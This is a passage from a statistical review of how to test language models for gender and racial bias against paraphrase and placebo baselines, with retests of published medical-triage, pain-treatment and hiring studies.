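| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 points |

Young and Matthews decided in advance that a flip rate above 15% would indicate systematic bias. Only Nemotron exceeded this threshold, but its flips went in both directions almost equally. When Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both versions, Nemotron's ratings differed even more often, in 63.5% of pairs, so most of its flips are probably noise. DeepSeek had the largest net shift, even though its flip rate was below the threshold. In cases of chest pain, 91 of its flips went against the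 female version and ten against the male version.

Opposite effects on different patients can cancel out, so a small net shift doesn't prove that a model treats people fairly. Researchers should report both the amount and the direction of change.

Tests of direction are also better at detecting small, consistent shifts. When an edit changes the log-odds of an answer with probability *p* by a small amount δ, the JSD is about

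$$\mathrm{JSD} \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{8\ln 2}$$

Squaring δ removes its sign and makes small effects smaller. Suppose any rewording shifts the log-odds by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the target edit also raises them by 0.2 in every case. The average of δ² is then 0.25 for the placebo and 0.29 for the target edit, a small difference compared with the variation between cases. With 100 equally uncertain cases, a t-test on the JSDs would typically give a *t* of about 0.7, while a t-test on the signed changes in log-odds would give about 2.8.

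### A regression on log-odds

A regression coefficient can estimate both the direction and the size of a consistent shift. Yang and colleagues use it for edits that can go either way, such as swapping a text about a man to one about a woman or the reverse. Let *d*ᵢ be +1 if the edit changes case *i* to female and −1 if it changes it to male. Let Δᵢ now be the log-odds of an answer after the target edit minus the log-odds after the placebo edit. The model is

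$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where β is the effect of a swap to female and ε is whatever remains. Because *d*ᵢ is always +1 or −1, the estimate of β is simply the average of *d*ᵢΔᵢ. For example, suppose two swaps to female change the log-odds by −0.7 and −0.2 relative to the placebo, and two swaps to male change them by +0.6 and +0.5. The estimate is (−0.7 − 0.2 − 0.6 − 0.5)/4 = −0.5.

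Including equal numbers of swaps in each direction also cancels any effect that is the same in both. For example, if any gender swap makes a text slightly odd, and the oddness raises the log-odds by 0.1 whichever way the swap goes, this adds 0.1 to *d*ᵢΔᵢ for half the cases and subtracts 0.1 for the other half.

Yang and colleagues tested this approach on Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They took 4,472 biographies, split equally among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, and asked two Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse. They swapped all the gendered words and compared the change in the log-odds of "professor" with the change after a paraphrase of matching length. They expected changing male words to female ones to lower the log-odds, since people and texts often associate men with higher-status jobs.

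| Excess over the paraphrase | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.6 points | 0.7 points |
| JSD | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Regression coefficient | −0.52 | −0.49 |

Changing the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit in both models. Using a fixed sentence as the placebo ("This profile has been viewed") gave nearly the same coefficients, and so did a separate set of 1,724 biographies. On that smaller set, the 8B model's excess flip rate was no longer significant (p = 0.093), but its JSD and coefficient still were.

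An excess flip rate of 0.7 percentage points is about 31 of the 4,472 biographies. The rate is so low because the models were nearly certain about most people's professions. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 could change the answer only for the few biographies whose log-odds were already near zero. If the log-odds followed a bell curve centred on zero, a shift of that size would flip about 1% of the answers, which is close to what the researchers found.

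The same shift would matter more in a task with more close decisions, where it could lower a probability from 0.50 to 0.38, but it might not be the same size in that task.

The p-values for the coefficients are below 10⁻²⁰, but this reflects the large sample and the consistency of the shift more than its size. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as substitutes for survey respondents, points out the same problem with *Cohen's d* for paired data, which divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. A model that shifts every respondent by nearly the same tiny amount gets a very large *d*. Reporting the shift in log-odds, with some examples in probabilities, gives readers a better idea of its size.

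### When the model gives no probabilities

Some companies' services provide only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and others provide none. If an answer is missing from a partial list, the researcher can give it the lowest probability on the list. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) does this to test whether a company's model has changed. The answer's true probability can't be higher than the assigned value but may be much lower, so the method can hide changes in the probabilities of unlikely answers.

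If the service provides no probabilities, the researcher can run each prompt several times and use the share of "yes" answers, as *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) does. With ten runs and a true probability of 0.9, this estimate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is too imprecise for a single case, but the average over many cases can still be useful. If all ten answers are the same, the estimated log-odds are infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to both the "yes" and "no" counts, so that counts of 10 and 0 become 10.5 and 0.5.

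Sampling also inflates the JSD. Two sets of ten answers to the same prompt usually differ a little by chance, and at a probability of 0.9 their average JSD is about 0.04. That is twice the JSD of the real change from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues account for this in their comparison against reruns with a *permutation test*. For each message, they pool ten answers to the original prompt and ten to the edited one, shuffle them, and divide them into two new groups of ten. They do this 10,000 times and count how often the average JSD over all messages is at least as large as it was before shuffling.

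This test only shows whether the edit has a larger effect than sampling noise. To compare the edit with a placebo, the researcher should run the target and placebo versions the same number of times and subtract the placebo's JSD from the target's. Chance inflates both JSDs by about the same amount, so most of the inflation cancels.

When a model reasons before answering, researchers often need repeated runs even if its probabilities are available. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) points out that those probabilities depend on the reasoning. If the reasoning concludes that the patient should come in, the probability of "yes" will be close to 1, even if the model would have reached the opposite conclusion in four runs out of ten. To estimate the overall probability, the researcher has to generate several chains of reasoning for each prompt and average the results.

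### When the model writes free text

The most direct way to analyse free text is to sort the responses into categories, such as "advises a visit" and "doesn't", and then use the measures for fixed answers. Another language model usually does the sorting. Kaplan used one in a study of how fine-tuning changes models' behaviour. When this classifier labelled 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. It accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models under test, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the classifier would.

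Kaplan also checked the whole procedure by comparing two sets of replies from the same model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in self-interested behaviour excluded zero in two of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. A researcher who edits prompts can make the same check by collecting two sets of responses to the original prompts.

Kaplan argues that a classifier's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change. They may differ in a test of gender bias, because a response about a female patient is likely to contain "she" and the classifier may react to that word. It could then judge the same advice differently for men and women, and the researcher would mistake the classifier's bias for the tested model's. Replacing gendered words with neutral ones before classification would reduce this risk.

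Categories can also miss partial changes, such as advice that still recommends a visit but sounds less urgent. A judge that rates urgency from 1 to 7 can detect these changes. The researcher can then compare the ratings with a paired t-test and see the direction of the change.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare responses without sorting them into categories. They collect several responses to the original prompt and several to the edited one, then convert each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measure how similar the original responses are to one another and to the edited responses. If the edit has no effect, these two sets of similarities should look alike. They measure the difference between the two sets with JSD and obtain a p-value by shuffling the responses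 between the two prompts.

This method works with any model and doesn't require the researcher to know in advance how the responses might change. However, a significant result shows only that the meaning changed somehow. If the model gives a man and a woman identical advice but refers to them as "he" and "she", the test may detect only the difference in pronouns. A classifier or a rating is better suited to finding out whether the advice changed. The researcher still needs to measure the same difference for a placebo edit.

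## Testing against many wordings at once

A single paraphrase is one draw from a large family of possible wordings. GPT-5.2 replaced "somewhat" with "fairly" in the message about sneezing, but it could have chosen "rather" or "quite", and the model under test might have reacted differently to each. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, give a striking example. They asked Llama 3 8B "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" 168,700 times, and it answered "yes" about 87% of the time. When they wrote "R.A. Fisher" instead, the figure was about 95%. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the second version also changed "great" to "a great man", so the full stops may not explain the whole gap.)

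Which paraphrase happens to be chosen matters less when every case has its own. Over the 919 MedQA questions, unusually disruptive and unusually gentle paraphrases roughly balance out. The choice matters much more for a conclusion about one case. It also matters much more for wording that all the cases share, such as the question at the end of the prompt, because the study samples that wording only once, however many cases there are.

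### Three null hypotheses

A *null hypothesis* is the claim that a statistical test tries to rule out. For a target edit there are at least three candidates, listed here from the easiest to rule out to the hardest:

| Null hypothesis | Claim about the target edit | What ruling it out shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun null | Its answers follow the same probabilities as reruns of the original prompt | The edit changed something |
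| Paraphrase null | It moves the answers no further, on average, than one paraphrase of each case | The edit disturbs the answers more than that rewording does |
| Range null | Its answer probability lies within the range that equivalent wordings of the original produce | Ordinary rewording does not produce such a probability |

In an invented example, a model recommends a visit with probability 0.87 for the original prompt and 0.93 after a gender swap. Five equivalent wordings of the original give 0.82, 0.86, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.95. With about 400 runs of each prompt, a researcher would probably detect the difference between 0.87 and 0.93 and reject the rerun null. If she compares the swap with a single paraphrase, the result depends on which one she uses, because the swap moved the probability by six points, more than four of the wordings did but less than the one at 0.95. The range null is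 not rejected, since 0.93 lies between 0.82 and 0.95.

### Comparing an edit with reruns

Rauba and colleagues test the rerun null by comparing the meanings of whole responses. They pool the responses to the two prompts and randomly split them into two new groups, repeating this *B* times. The p-value is (1 + *c*)/(1 + *B*), where *c* is the number of splits that produce a difference at least as large as the one between the original groups.

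If the edit has no effect, the labels "original" and "edited" are arbitrary, so the shuffles show how large a difference chance alone produces. Rauba and colleagues shuffle the responses rather than the similarity scores because each response contributes to many scores, so the scores are not independent. Shuffling needs no further calls to the model.

The arithmetic is sound, but the rerun null is easy to reject. Even a harmless edit violates it if the answers shift slightly, and a sensitive enough test will detect the shift. Rauba and colleagues put instructions such as "Act as a doctor" in front of a healthcare question, expecting four medical roles to make no difference. None of the four had a significant effect with their usual embedding model, but all four did with each of three other embedding models (p < 0.01 each time). The size of the effect was more informative than the p-value.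 With those three models, the comedian and child roles scored between 0.23 and 0.48, and the medical roles between 0.02 and 0.09.

Rauba and colleagues also tried setting the threshold with harmless edits. They asked models for advice on heart disease, then edited details that should not matter, such as the patient's name, and details that should, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in a different risk group. When they set the threshold so that 5% of the harmless edits counted as changes, the test picked out only 2% to 23% of the important ones, depending on the model. Random guessing would pick out 5%. The experiment can't show whether the test is weak or the models ignored the cholesterol level.

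The most direct evidence that beating reruns is not enough is the triage experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which only two of the 14 effects that beat reruns also beat a paraphrase. The table shows on how many of the three questions each edit beat each comparison:

| Target edit | Llama 8B: beat reruns | Llama 8B: beat paraphrase | Llama 70B: beat reruns | Llama 70B: beat paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
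| Gender swapped | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Gender removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain language | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Colourful language | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Even those two passed under a lenient standard. Yang and colleagues counted an effect as beating the paraphrase if any of their five measures was significant. No effect would have passed if they had required all five.

Wording may not explain the whole drop, because the paraphrase test is also more demanding. It requires one difference to be larger than another, not just two sets of answers to differ. It also uses next-token probabilities or the majority of three answers, instead of ten sampled answers per prompt. A cleaner experiment would also apply the ten-answer test to the paraphrases, but Yang and colleagues drew ten answers only for the originals and the target edits. If answers to the paraphrases differed from reruns of the originals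 about as often as answers to the stylistic rewrites did, wording sensitivity would be the obvious explanation.

### Sharing the random draws between runs

Researchers can also remove sampling noise instead of measuring it. *Coupled sampling* reuses the same random draws for two runs, so that any difference in the output must come from something else. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, do this with a standard method called the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible next token *i*, the software adds a random number g_i to the model's score z_i and picks the token with the highest total:

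$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i\,(z_i + g_i), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

Each u_i is a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, this method selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. The g_i are the only source of randomness, so if the researcher saves and reuses them, the prompt and the model fully determine the output.

For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the probability of "yes" before an edit and *q* the probability after it. Independent runs disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and coupled runs disagree with probability |p − q|, the size of the shift. If the edit leaves the probability unchanged, coupled runs never disagree. If it lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.85, independent runs disagree 22% of the time and coupled runs 5%.

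But a paraphrase that lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.85 also flips 5% of coupled answers. Sharing the draws doesn't affect wording sensitivity, because the wording changes the scores z_i, not the random numbers. Yang and colleagues therefore regard coupling and paraphrase baselines as complementary.

Ravfogel and colleagues edited models rather than prompts, and found that even with sampling noise removed, changing how a model handles gender also altered completions that had nothing to do with gender. Removing this noise requires control over how the software picks tokens, which researchers have with an open model but usually not with a company's service. And when there are more than two possible answers, different ways of sharing the random draws give different flip rates, even though the answer probabilities are the same.

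### Comparing an edit with a range of wordings

Acharyya and colleagues test the range null for yes-or-no questions. The researcher first defines a family of wordings that she considers equivalent. If their probabilities of "yes" run from *a* to *b*, and the edited prompt's probability is *p′*, the null hypothesis is

$$a \le p' \le b$$

She doesn't know *a* or *b*, so she samples *m* wordings from the family, runs each one *r* times and records its share of "yes" answers, p̂_j. She does the same for the edited prompt to get p̂′. The test statistic is the distance from the edited prompt to the nearest wording:

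$$T = \min_j |\hat{p}_j - \hat{p}'|$$

If *T* exceeds a threshold ε, she rejects the null. In the invented example with five wordings, the value nearest to 0.93 is either 0.91 or 0.95, so *T* is 0.02.

The threshold has to allow for gaps between the sampled wordings. Suppose the family's probabilities are spread evenly from *a* to *b*, and the edited prompt sits right at one end. Each sampled wording then has a probability of ε/(b − a) of falling within ε of it, so the probability that all of them miss, causing a false alarm, is

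$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{b-a}\right)^m$$

For a range from 0.4 to 0.6 and a false positive rate of 10%, a threshold of 0.02 requires 22 wordings. With five wordings, the threshold would have to be about 0.074, and the test would miss many edits that moved the probability just outside the range.

That calculation assumes the researcher knows each wording's probability exactly. In practice she has to estimate the probabilities, so Acharyya and colleagues add a term of up to 2m/√r to the error bound, for m wordings run r times each. The term shrinks slowly as r grows, and with ten wordings, keeping it below 0.1 takes more than 40,000 runs of each. The bound covers the worst case, and in their simulations it was often much higher than the actual error rate, but they offer no guarantee for smaller samples.

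In their main experiment, they built the family of wordings by varying Fisher's title, the form of his name, "was a" or "worked as a", and "statistician" or "biostatistician". The first estimate of the range alone took 1,000 calls (20 wordings, 50 runs each). The test then rejected far less often when they changed "RA" to "R.A.". It still detected the change when they called Fisher a geneticist, and detected it more easily when they called him a eugenicist. The smallest number of calls that met their 10% guarantee was two million. The whole experiment took about 20 million prompts, 100 hours on one graphics processor and $200. That is practical for a single question to a small model, but a study of 100 patients would need a new family of wordings for each patient.

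The result also depends on which wordings the researcher includes in the family. A biostatistician is arguably not the same as a statistician, and each loose paraphrase like this can widen the range and make the null harder to reject. A harmful effect can also fall within the range. If a gender swap lowers the probability of a clinic visit by three percentage points under every wording, and the wordings range from 0.82 to 0.95, most of the swapped prompts will still fall within that range, even though women would be sent to the clinic less often. The range null works for detecting unusual answers, but it is a poor test for a small, consistent bias.

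### Averaging the effect over wordings

A consistent bias is easier to see in the average difference across a family of wordings. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) test whether that average is zero. They study market research with simulated customers, using ten models from the Mistral and Qwen families to play 100 shoppers of different ages, jobs and incomes. In each prompt, they quoted a customer who wanted sneakers (in one of 50 wordings) or boots (in one of 25) and asked whether the shopper would be interested too. In a prompt experiment, the shoppers correspond to cases and the product to the factor under test.

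Their statistical model works in log-odds, written here as logit. If p_i is shopper *i*'s basic probability of saying "yes", then for wording *j* of messages A and B,

$$\mathrm{logit}(p^A_{ij}) = \mathrm{logit}(p_i) + u^A_j + e^A_{ij}$$

$$\mathrm{logit}(p^B_{ij}) = \mathrm{logit}(p_i) + \beta + u^B_j + e^B_{ij}$$

Here β is the effect of the product, *u* is the part of a wording's effect that all shoppers share, and *e* is the part specific to one shopper. The paper prints the same wording effects for both messages, but those effects would then cancel out and the usual tests would work. The problem arises when each message has its own wordings, as in the experiment.

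Researchers often analyse such data with the *sign test*, which counts how many shoppers lean towards each product, or the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which also ranks the sizes of their preferences. Both treat the shoppers as independent. If the wordings for sneakers happen to be slightly more inviting and 40 of 50 shoppers lean towards sneakers, the sign test gives a p-value of about 0.00002. But all 50 shoppers saw the same few sentences, so their agreement partly reflects the wording. Adding more shoppers would lower the p-value without correcting this error.

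To measure the error rate, Helm and Priebe divided the sneaker wordings into two halves and compared them as if they described different products. Any significant preference was a false positive, and a sound test should produce one about 5% of the time. These are the ranges for nine models, using five wordings and five repeats (the tenth model always said "yes"):

| Test | 10 shoppers | 50 shoppers |
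|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 0% to 32% | 35% to 71% |
| Helm and Priebe's test | 1% to 5% | 2% to 7% |

Their own test uses the wording as the unit of evidence, rather than the shopper. For each wording *j*, it averages the difference between the two messages over all shoppers and repeats to get d_j. The test statistic is the average of the d_j. If the product has no effect, each d_j is as likely to be positive as negative, so the test randomly flips their signs many times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

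Suppose six wordings of a prompt give differences of 4, 6, 3, −1, 5 and 7 percentage points between the original and the target edit, an average of 4. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign the signs, and four of them give an average of at least 4 or at most −4, so the p-value is 4/64, or 0.0625. The lowest possible p-value with six wordings is 2/64, or 0.031, which requires all six differences to have the same sign.

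Helm and Priebe estimate that between 9% and 48% of the variation due to wording was shared across shoppers, depending on the model. The family of wordings was loosely defined, which may have raised the total variation. It includes "running shoes" and a question about whether sneakers are available, which a shopper could reasonably respond to differently.

### Dividing 1,000 calls

Suppose a researcher can afford 1,000 calls to test a gender swap, 500 for each version of the prompt. She can divide each 500 among *N* cases, *M* wordings of the question that all the cases share, and *R* repeats. The standard error of the average effect is then given by

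$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{cw}^2}{NM} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{NMR}$$

The first three terms represent how much the swap's effect varies between cases, between wordings, and between particular combinations of the two. The last represents sampling noise. As an illustration, take standard deviations of 10, 5 and 5 percentage points for the first three, and 70 for the difference between two single answers, which is about right for a close decision:

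| Cases | Wordings | Repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 10 | 6.1 points |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 50 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 3.8 points |

Sampling noise contributes the same amount to every row, because *N* × *M* × *R* is always 500. Adding repeats reduces only this noise, while adding cases or wordings also reduces other sources of error. With 50 cases and one wording, even unlimited repeats would leave a standard error of 5.2 points, which is larger than the error from 1,000 calls spread over ten wordings. If the model's answer probabilities are available, one-word answers don't need repeats. A placebo version of every prompt would add another 500 calls.

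Helm and Priebe's data show the same pattern. The table gives the percentage of trials in which their test detected a difference between sneakers and boots, using ten shoppers. The first column used 250 calls per message and the other two used 1,000:

| Model | 5 wordings, 5 repeats | 5 wordings, 20 repeats | 20 wordings, 5 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 11 | 14 | 42 |
| Mistral 8B | 16 | 18 | 49 |
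| Mistral 14B | 47 | 52 | 85 |
| Mistral Large | 15 | 18 | 49 |
| Qwen 8B | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Qwen 14B | 62 | 61 | 100 |
| Qwen 32B | 27 | 28 | 73 |

Quadrupling the repeats made almost no difference, but quadrupling the wordings helped every model in the table. (The three smallest Qwen models said "yes" to nearly everything, and the test detected almost nothing in them.)

The last column somewhat exaggerates the benefit of more wordings. With five wordings there are only 32 sign patterns, so the exact p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625, and the test should never be significant at the 5% level. The detections in the first two columns must come from estimating the p-value with random flips. A researcher testing at the 5% level needs at least six wordings. With a single wording, the p-value is always 1, because flipping the sign of one difference doesn't change its size. Helm and Priebe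 are therefore wrong to state that, with enough shoppers, the test will detect any real effect even with one wording.

In their simulations, extra wordings were also more useful than extra shoppers. But the product had the same effect on every shopper's log-odds in those simulations. A gender swap may affect some patients much more than others, and then some of the budget needs to go to extra cases, as in the last row of the invented example.

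The balance changes again if every case has its own paraphrases, as in the triage experiments. Wording effects then differ from case to case and average out over many cases, so σ_w is close to zero. It is best to use as many cases as possible with one wording each, and add wordings only when the cases run out. With 100 patient messages and 500 calls per version, that would mean five wordings of each message.

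Adding a second model may be more useful than adding more wordings. Mistral 8B preferred sneakers and Qwen 8B preferred boots, and testing only one of them would have missed this disagreement, however many wordings were used.

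## Published bias findings retested with a placebo

Yang and colleagues used placebo edits to retest three published studies, two on medical decisions and one on decisions such as hiring and lending. In each case, rewording the prompt also changed the models' answers, and few of the original effects could be distinguished from the effect of rewording. The evidence against the original claims is most convincing for gender in medical triage and least convincing for hiring and lending, where the original claim was about the direction of a bias and the retest measured only its size.

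### Gender and style in medical triage

The patient messages and triage questions in the earlier sections come from MedPerturb, a dataset for testing whether clinically irrelevant details affect models' responses. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four models with 36 medical students. Half of the 100 messages came from Reddit, and half were questions from cancer patients, each with a medical summary by GPT-4. A small Llama model produced four edited versions of every message: one swapped the patient's gender, one removed it, one made the patient sound uncertain, and one made the patient sound colourful. Three students read each version, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

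For nearly every edit and question, the students' answers to the original and edited messages shared more mutual information than the models' answers did. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and style influence models more than they influence clinicians, possibly because the models rely on those cues.

Mutual information is a poor measure for this comparison because it is low when nearly all the answers are the same, even if none of them changes. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or referrals, while the students' answers were more mixed. Some of the gap between students and models therefore probably reflects how one-sided the models' answers were.

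The original study also contains a rough noise floor. On the cancer cases, Gourabathina and colleagues told the models to act as an oncologist instead of a physician, with the temperature at zero. Depending on the question, this changed 12% to 16% of the smaller Llama model's answers, 4% to 10% of the larger one's and 2% to 6% of GPT-4's. They took this to mean that minor prompt changes make little difference, and kept the check separate from the main study. The edit isn't a perfect placebo, because an oncologist might reasonably give a cancer patient different advice, but they could have used these figures as a rough baseline for the flip rates from the gender edits.

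Yang and colleagues repeated the gender and style experiment on two Llama models, with a paraphrase matched to each edited message. They ran 120 tests, covering four edits, three questions, two models and five measures. Five tests were significant after correction, all for colourful language on the 8B model. Since the five measures describe the same responses, the 120 tests amount to 24 separate comparisons. Two of these showed an effect, with colourful language affecting the 8B model's answers about managing at home and about needing a visit.

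None of the gender tests was significant. Swapping or removing the patient's gender flipped at most one more answer in 100 than the paraphrase did, and in five of the 12 comparisons it flipped fewer. This removes the evidence that the models are especially sensitive to gender, though it doesn't prove that they ignore it.

### The colourful messages

The only edit that still had an effect in the retest changed more than style. In an example from the original paper, a cancer patient who almost fainted asks whether she can do anything to feel better. In the colourful version, she is "totally freaked out" and asks whether she should be "heading to the emergency room, pronto". A doctor could reasonably treat that version as more urgent.

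The medical students apparently did change their answers when the messages were colourful. On the cancer cases, their majority answer about managing at home matched the models' for 38% of the original messages and 94% of the colourful ones. Most of the models hardly ever recommended managing at home for these patients, so nearly all of that change must have come from the students. They seem to have recommended it in about 60% of cases with the original messages and under 10% with the colourful ones.

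The 8B model seems to have moved in the opposite direction from the students, who sent the alarmed patients to get care. Yang and colleagues' measures ignore direction, but their counts imply it. The model recommended managing at home for only ten of the 100 original messages, and colourful language flipped at least 26 of its answers. At most ten of those flips could go from "yes" to "no" on managing at home, so at least 16 went from "no" to "yes", and the model told more of the alarmed patients to manage by themselves. This is more worrying than a high flip rate, and neither paper draws attention to it.

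The retest had no human readers, so it doesn't settle whether models are less steady than clinicians. A model that reacts to any rewording could easily be less steady than a clinician without being especially sensitive to gender. The students' answers would also vary somewhat without a gender change, since different students read each version and they agreed only moderately. A fair comparison would give paraphrases to both the models and the clinicians.

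### Race and gender in pain treatment

*Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models would deny pain medication to some groups more than others. A clinician wrote 50 test cases in which every patient should receive treatment. The researchers combined each case with eight patient profiles, one for each combination of four races and two genders, and gave each profile a typical first name. This produced 400 prompts and 28 pairs of groups to compare. They measured the probability that GPT-2 Large or GPT-3 would answer "no" to treatment.

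The differences were small but often consistent. GPT-3's average probability of refusal was 26.6% for Black women and 24.8% for White men, and 13 of the 28 pairs differed significantly after correction. The probability of refusal never reached 50%, so at temperature zero GPT-3 would have chosen treatment for every patient and its flip rate would have been zero. GPT-2 showed clear differences in seven pairs, mostly to the disadvantage of Asian men.

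As future work, Logé and colleagues suggested describing the patient with a word unrelated to race or gender, such as "green" or "short", to address concerns about the models' consistency across prompts. This is close to a modern placebo edit, although "green" could suggest that the patient is ill.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Large. They found significant differences in five of the 28 pairs, and in three of those five, Asian men were refused more often. They then paraphrased one group's version from each pair, changing about as many tokens as differed between the two groups' versions. The paraphrase significantly changed the probability of refusal in 18 of the 28 pairs, including four of the five with a significant difference between groups. They concluded that the apparent racial bias may largely reflect general sensitivity to the prompt.

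That overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 18 of 28 pairs have a significant paraphrase effect, five pairs chosen at random would include about three of them on average. Two significant effects can also differ in size, so the researchers have to compare the two effects directly to find out whether race matters more than rewording.

They did this in a separate regression on male patients. The table shows GPT-2's log-odds of offering treatment after a change of race from White, minus its log-odds after a placebo edit to the White version:

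| Placebo | White to Black | White to Asian | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched paraphrase | +0.117 | −0.004 | 0.121 |
| Fixed sentence | +0.034 | −0.087 | 0.121 |

Only the result for Asian patients against the fixed sentence was significant. Using the paraphrase as the baseline instead raised both estimates by the same 0.083, which suggests that the paraphrase made GPT-2 less willing to treat. Every change of race started from the White version, so this effect didn't cancel out as it does when half the swaps go each way. Against the paraphrase, GPT-2 appears to favour Black patients over White ones. The test was one-sided, for bias in favour of White patients, and its p-value of 0.999 would correspond to a significant result in the other direction.

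The last column doesn't depend on the placebo. GPT-2's log-odds of treatment were 0.121 lower for Asian men than for Black men, and the separate test of refusal probabilities also found a significant difference between these groups (p < 0.0001). Both edits replace the race and the name in the same places, so general sensitivity to editing is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

GPT-2 may still not be responding to race. Each group had its own set of names, and GPT-2 might have reacted to names such as "Kwok" or "Huy" because they were rare in its training data. Logé and colleagues noticed that both models sometimes called the patient "Patient C" instead of using the right name, mostly when the name was Asian. In the retest, GPT-2 also refused Asian men more often than Asian women, which race alone can't explain. Swapping one Asian man's name for another's would help separate these possibilities,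 but neither study did this.

Newer models show less sign of a problem. Yang and colleagues found no significant bias against Black or Asian patients in two Qwen3 models with either placebo. They also report that Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, found no significant overall bias on these cases in eight models. That study's sample prompt calls the patient "Patient D" and states only race and gender, so it also lacks the names that GPT-2 may have reacted to.

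### Hiring, lending and other decisions

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) covers a much wider range of decisions. Its dataset, DiscrimEval, has 70 scenarios, including whether to offer someone a job, approve a loan or grant parole. In every scenario "yes" is the favourable answer. The researchers filled in each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, then gave the resulting 9,450 prompts to Anthropic's Claude 2.0.

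*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* measured discrimination as the average difference in the log-odds of "yes" between a group and a reference profile, a white 60-year-old man. A score of +1 means that a 50% probability of "yes" for the reference profile would become 73% for the group. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over the reference, and was less favourable to people over 60. When the prompts conveyed race and gender through names instead of explicit labels, the effects were much smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

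Unlike the two medical studies, this one tested its main result under several wordings. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rewrite the scenarios in six ways, including as a formal bulleted list, in emotional language and with typos. The direction of the effects stayed largely the same, but their size varied, with emotional language increasing them and the bulleted list reducing them. This is good evidence that the direction is consistent across wordings, but it doesn't show how far the answers would have moved if the demographic details had stayed the same. The researchers also acknowledge that different phrasing could still alter their conclusions.

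Another result suggests that the model was using the demographic details. When the prompt told Claude that discrimination was illegal, or asked it to ignore demographics, the average score fell to about 0.15, while its decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the originals. There is no obvious reason why an instruction to ignore demographics would remove an effect of incidental wording. Testing a neutral paragraph of the same length would have made this argument stronger, because any added text can change a model's answers.

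Yang and colleagues retested DiscrimEval on two Llama models, not on Claude. They compared 14 profiles with the same reference and matched a paraphrase to each change in every scenario. The table gives some of the average changes in log-odds before any comparison with the paraphrase:

| Change from a white 60-year-old man | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Non-binary | +0.20 | +0.70 |
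| Black | +0.25 | +1.00 |
| Asian | +0.15 | +0.69 |
| Hispanic | +0.23 | +0.77 |
| Native American | +0.19 | +0.89 |
| Aged 20 | −0.09 | +0.06 |
| Aged 80 | +0.02 | −0.54 |
| Aged 100 | −0.16 | −0.72 |

The larger model's pattern resembles Claude's, and some of the changes are large. But none of the 14 profiles had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase on any of the five measures, for either model. On the 70B model, seven profiles had at least one p-value below 0.05, but none met the corrected threshold of about 0.0036.

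This doesn't refute the original claim, even for the Llama models, because the claim was about the direction of the change and all five measures test only its size. A consistent preference for Black applicants could therefore score no higher than a paraphrase that moved the answers just as far in both directions.

Yang and colleagues say that their regression applies less directly here, because each profile is a separate category compared with a single reference. They had the log-odds after both the demographic edit and the paraphrase for every scenario, so they could have averaged the signed differences and run a paired t-test, which is simpler. Without that result, it isn't clear whether the +1.00 for Black applicants is a consistent preference or the average of large shifts in both directions.

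The word "white" in the reference profile may also have distorted the race results. Kohankhaki and colleagues suspected that the word's rarity affects models. If "white" lowers the odds of "yes", replacing it with any other race will look like a preference for that race. This would also help explain why Claude's preferences shrank when names replaced the labels. It can't explain the gender results, because both versions of those prompts include "white".

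### Comparing a description with no description

The choice of baseline also affects newer audits. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two models programming problems and compared prompts containing one of 18 descriptions of the user's nationality, gender and experience with a prompt containing none. With the descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 1.54 percentage points lower on average. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose by 3.4% to 5.7% with every description.

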